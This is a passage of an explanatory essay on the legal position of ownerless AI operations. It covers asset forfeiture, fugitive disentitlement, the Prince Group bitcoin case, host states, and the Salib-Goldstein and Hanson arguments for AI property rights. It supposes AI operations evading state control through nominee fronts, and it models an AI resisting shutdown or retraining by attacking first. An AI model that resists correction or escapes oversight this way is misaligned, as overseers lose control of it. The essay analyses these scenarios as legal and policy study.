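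If federal marshals seized the servers in Virginia, the operation itself could not contest the seizure, because the statute lets a "person" file a claim and the operation is not legally a person. A nominee could file one, but she would have to answer under oath if the government asked who she is and how she is connected to the servers. If the manufacturer had not been paid and knew nothing of the crime, it could claim the $30 million resale value, provided it held a security interest in the servers. Without one it would probably get nothing, because the statute does not treat an ordinary creditor as an owner.

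Existing forfeiture laws apply to property linked to listed crimes, such as fraud and money laundering, and being run by software is not a listed crime. A government would therefore probably need a new statute to outlaw ownerless AI operations that had committed no other crime.

The operation could not safely call the police, because they would be looking for it. The law does give criminals some protection from thieves. New York's highest court held in 1923 that a person could be guilty of stealing whiskey from someone who possessed it illegally. But theft usually means taking something from a person with a better right to it, and the operation is not a person. If the police recovered servers stolen from the operation, they would hand them to the government.

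### Owners who cannot contest a forfeiture

Even a legal person can lose the chance to defend property. Under fugitive disentitlement, a judge can bar people who are evading criminal charges from contesting a related forfeiture in court. The federal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC 2466*, covers people who know about an arrest warrant and stay out of the country to avoid prosecution. It does not apply to someone in custody elsewhere for a crime committed there.

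American prosecutors used the rule against Kim Dotcom and others behind the file-sharing site Megaupload, who were fighting extradition from abroad. In February 2015 a federal judge in Virginia struck out their claims to assets in New Zealand and Hong Kong without considering the merits. The next month he awarded those assets to the government by default. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the orders in 2016.

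According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Finn Batato*, the majority thought the group's heavy use of servers in Virginia created enough of a link to the court there. *United States v. Batato, et al*, a brief from NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that the statute violates the right to be heard. The court rejected that argument, but the American orders still needed help from authorities in New Zealand and Hong Kong to take effect.

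Under the same rule, a judge can also bar a company's claim if a fugitive holds a majority of its shares. In *United States v. 73DT Business Enterprises* (2025), a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order striking out two companies' claims in a case over bank accounts and two condominiums.

Fugitive disentitlement would rarely apply to the AI operation directly, because no court can issue a warrant to arrest software, and the operation already couldn't be a party to the case without legal personality. The rule matters more to the operation's front company, which could lose the servers without a hearing on who should own them if its nominee fled abroad to avoid charges.

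### The 127,271 bitcoin

The largest forfeiture case in American history shows how much an owner can lose even with lawyers and a network of companies. It concerns Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2025) describes dozens of businesses in more than thirty countries and accuses him of conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. Prosecutors say the group held trafficked workers in compounds and forced them to run online scams. Chen denies all the charges.

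In October 2025 the government also sued the bitcoin itself, then worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint In Rem* names as defendants "approximately 127,271 Bitcoin" and anything bought with them.

Chen had apparently lost the coins years earlier. Prosecutors allege that he stored them in 25 cryptocurrency wallets and personally kept the keys, the secret numbers that control the wallets. In December 2020 someone moved more than 127,000 bitcoin out of wallets linked to him in about two hours. *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire*, an article by MDF Law, a firm seeking scam victims as clients, describes a likely cause that his lawyers have put forward. The software that made the keys may have used only 32 bits of randomness, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer can search that many, but a properly made key is practically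 impossible to guess.

The theft went unreported for years. According to the lawyers' filing, the wallets' former holders sent more than 1,400 messages over the blockchain asking for the coins back, and nobody answered. The new holder could spend the coins on the network because it had the keys. An AI operation that kept its savings in cryptocurrency might choose its keys more carefully, but it would have no better remedy after a theft.

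The coins moved again in mid-2024. The government says it seized them on 23 July 2024 but has not explained how. A Chinese cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of carrying out the 2020 hack.

Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, where he faces criminal accusations. On 10 March his American lawyers asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case, arguing that the government has not connected the coins to a crime and that several photographs in its evidence have nothing to do with Prince Group. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists confirmed in *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure* that one photograph, of an injured man, came from a post about an accident with a plastic chair.

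Prosecutors replied that Chen had no standing to bring the motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). Live Bitcoin News' *Legal Battle Begins Over 127K Bitcoin Tied to Alleged Scam Network* reports that they also invoked fugitive disentitlement, which his lawyers said does not apply because he is in custody in China. The statute's wording gives his lawyers a serious argument if China is holding him for crimes committed there.

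Many other people claim the coins. The Justice Department has rejected many claims from scam victims, partly because they could not trace their losses to these coins. People with American court judgments against Iran say the coins came from mining in Iran with the government's support. In March 2026 a federal court in New York let hundreds of people injured in the 9/11 attacks pursue the coins, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025).

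As of late March 2026, Judge Rachel Kovner had not decided who would get the coins, and their value had fallen to about $9 billion. Chen could at least hire lawyers to demand an explanation of the seizure. If the coins had belonged to an AI operation with no front, other claimants could still have fought over them, but the operation could not have joined the case.

### Sheltered by a state

A friendly government could restore many of these services within its borders by giving the operation a charter, enforcing its contracts in local courts and posting police at its data centre. Foreign courts that recognised the charter would have a law under which the operation had the capacity to arbitrate. The charter would also give the operation a nationality for treaty claims. But many states would probably refuse to recognise it, so every entry in this column is partial and an inference.

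The host government could order the servers through a state-owned company. The manufacturer would then assess the government's credit rather than the software's, and might ship on ordinary terms if export rules allowed it. But once the servers arrived, the host could take them. The operation could seek a remedy only in the host's own courts, and investment treaties would not help because they protect foreign investors.

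The host might choose not to seize the servers if it expected to earn more that way. If the operation paid it $10 million a year, and the host valued each year's payment at 85% of the previous one, the future payments would be worth about $57 million, more than the $30 million it could get by selling the machines. But if the host could also seize the software and run it, it might gain all of the operation's earnings.

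A host's protection does not extend to assets abroad. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The next month, the United States filed an action to recover more than $1.1 billion of it, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

A sheltered operation is beyond the control of other states, but not necessarily of its host. If the host can cut off its electricity, it can also tell the operation what to do.

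### Services that cooperating copies do not need

Some of the services in the table would matter less to an AI operation than to a company. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because giving instructions inside an organisation can be cheaper than making a contract for every task. Copies of one AI system that share the same goals could replace contracts with instructions far more than a firm can, since they would not need employment contracts or wages, and one copy would have no reason to sue another over unfinished work.

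An operation with no owner also loses little by going without limited liability or entity shielding, unless it wants outside investors.

An operation run by copies of an AI depends on those copies continuing to cooperate. Copies that work for different customers, or that someone has tampered with, may end up with conflicting goals. The operation would then need a way to check which copies to trust, which courts would not provide even if it had access to them.

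An AI operation beyond state control would mainly lose the legal services it uses in dealing with outsiders. Even a hundred million loyal copies of an AI would need chips, electricity and buildings, which other people make or control. They would also have to get customers to pay. An operation that could supply more of its own needs would depend less on contracts, but its factories and power stations would still be in some state's territory.

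### Salib and Goldstein's case for private-law rights

The lack of legal rights might also make AI systems more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could push people and advanced AI systems into a conflict that leaves both worse off. They mean systems that are at least as capable as people, can carry out long plans, and have goals that people do not want.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Each side can foresee the other's move and gains by acting first.

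Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. In each pair, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI system's.

| | AI system holds back | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
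| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI system faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI system would not help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. If people gave it a legal right not to be switched off, they could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more powerful, and the right would benefit the system mainly at people's expense.

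Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. People could then give a system computing power in return for, say, a cure for a cancer. Contract rights alone would not be enough, because a payment is worth little to a system that cannot own it, or that cannot sue someone who destroys it.

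Trade changes the payoffs because it can continue only in peace. Suppose each side gains 1 a year from trade, starting now, and values each year's gain at 0.85 of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, which raises the payoff from peace from 3 to 9.7. This is more than the 5 available from a surprise attack, so peace becomes possible. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so each side also has to believe that the other wants peace.

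Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract between a company and an AI system not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce a sale of computing power, and many such sales give both sides something to lose. Salib and Goldstein also argue that the law already affects the conflict, because it backs the company's right to shut the system down and may forbid the trades that could prevent it.

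Legal rights would probably help AI systems most with large or first-time deals, as they do human traders. But their value would depend on courts treating AI systems fairly, because a system that expected every judge to side with humans would gain little from the right to sue.

### Hanson's argument and the main objections

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among capable robots to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant cares less about the locals' values than about whether they obey the law and have something to trade. Hanson thought that once robots far surpassed people, people would be more like retirees who depend on others to respect their savings. He hoped that robots would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, so that they would harm themselves if they stopped applying it to humans.

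That hope is weakest for cooperating copies. If they don't need property or contract law among themselves, they could ignore people's property without damaging a system they rely on. Hanson's argument works better for a world with many competing AI systems.

Another objection is that rights would help a misaligned system become powerful. It could legally save money, buy computing power and hire people until it was strong enough to attack. In the example, peace stops being worthwhile if the payoff from a surprise attack rises above 9.7. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen. They see private-law rights as a foundation for other rules, because legal penalties can deter a system only if it has something to lose.

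They also expect people to remain useful trading partners for longer than many assume. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing chips and could do some bookkeeping in half an hour. The bookkeeping would cost it $500 in lost design work, so it would gain by paying a slower human $60 to do it. But if the system could run another copy of itself to do the bookkeeping for a few dollars, it would have no reason to hire the human. And even when trade is better than no trade, a powerful system might gain more by taking the land and electricity that people use.

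The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have warned that giving AI systems rights could make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could allow a compulsory off-switch even if some future AI systems had the same basic legal status as human beings. They distinguish deleting a system from suspending it while saving its weights and current state. The law already lets governments restrict people's liberty through quarantine and pretrial detention, and a reversible suspension could follow similar rules. They also think a system with rights might cooperate, whereas one that expected deletion would resist.

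Alexander and Simon consider the problem already solved for AI systems with only the rights of a company, because the state can dissolve a company. Dissolution would end the company's ability to own property or sue, but it would not stop the software. Officials would still have to reach the machines or persuade whoever ran them to turn them off.

Offering rights might draw some operations back within reach of the law. To collect $5 million from a customer in court, an operation would have to identify itself and accept that the customer could sue it in return. To get credit, it would also have to keep enough property where a court could seize it. An operation paying a nominee $5.3 million a year might accept those terms. One that made its money by theft would probably refuse, since a court would make it give the money back.
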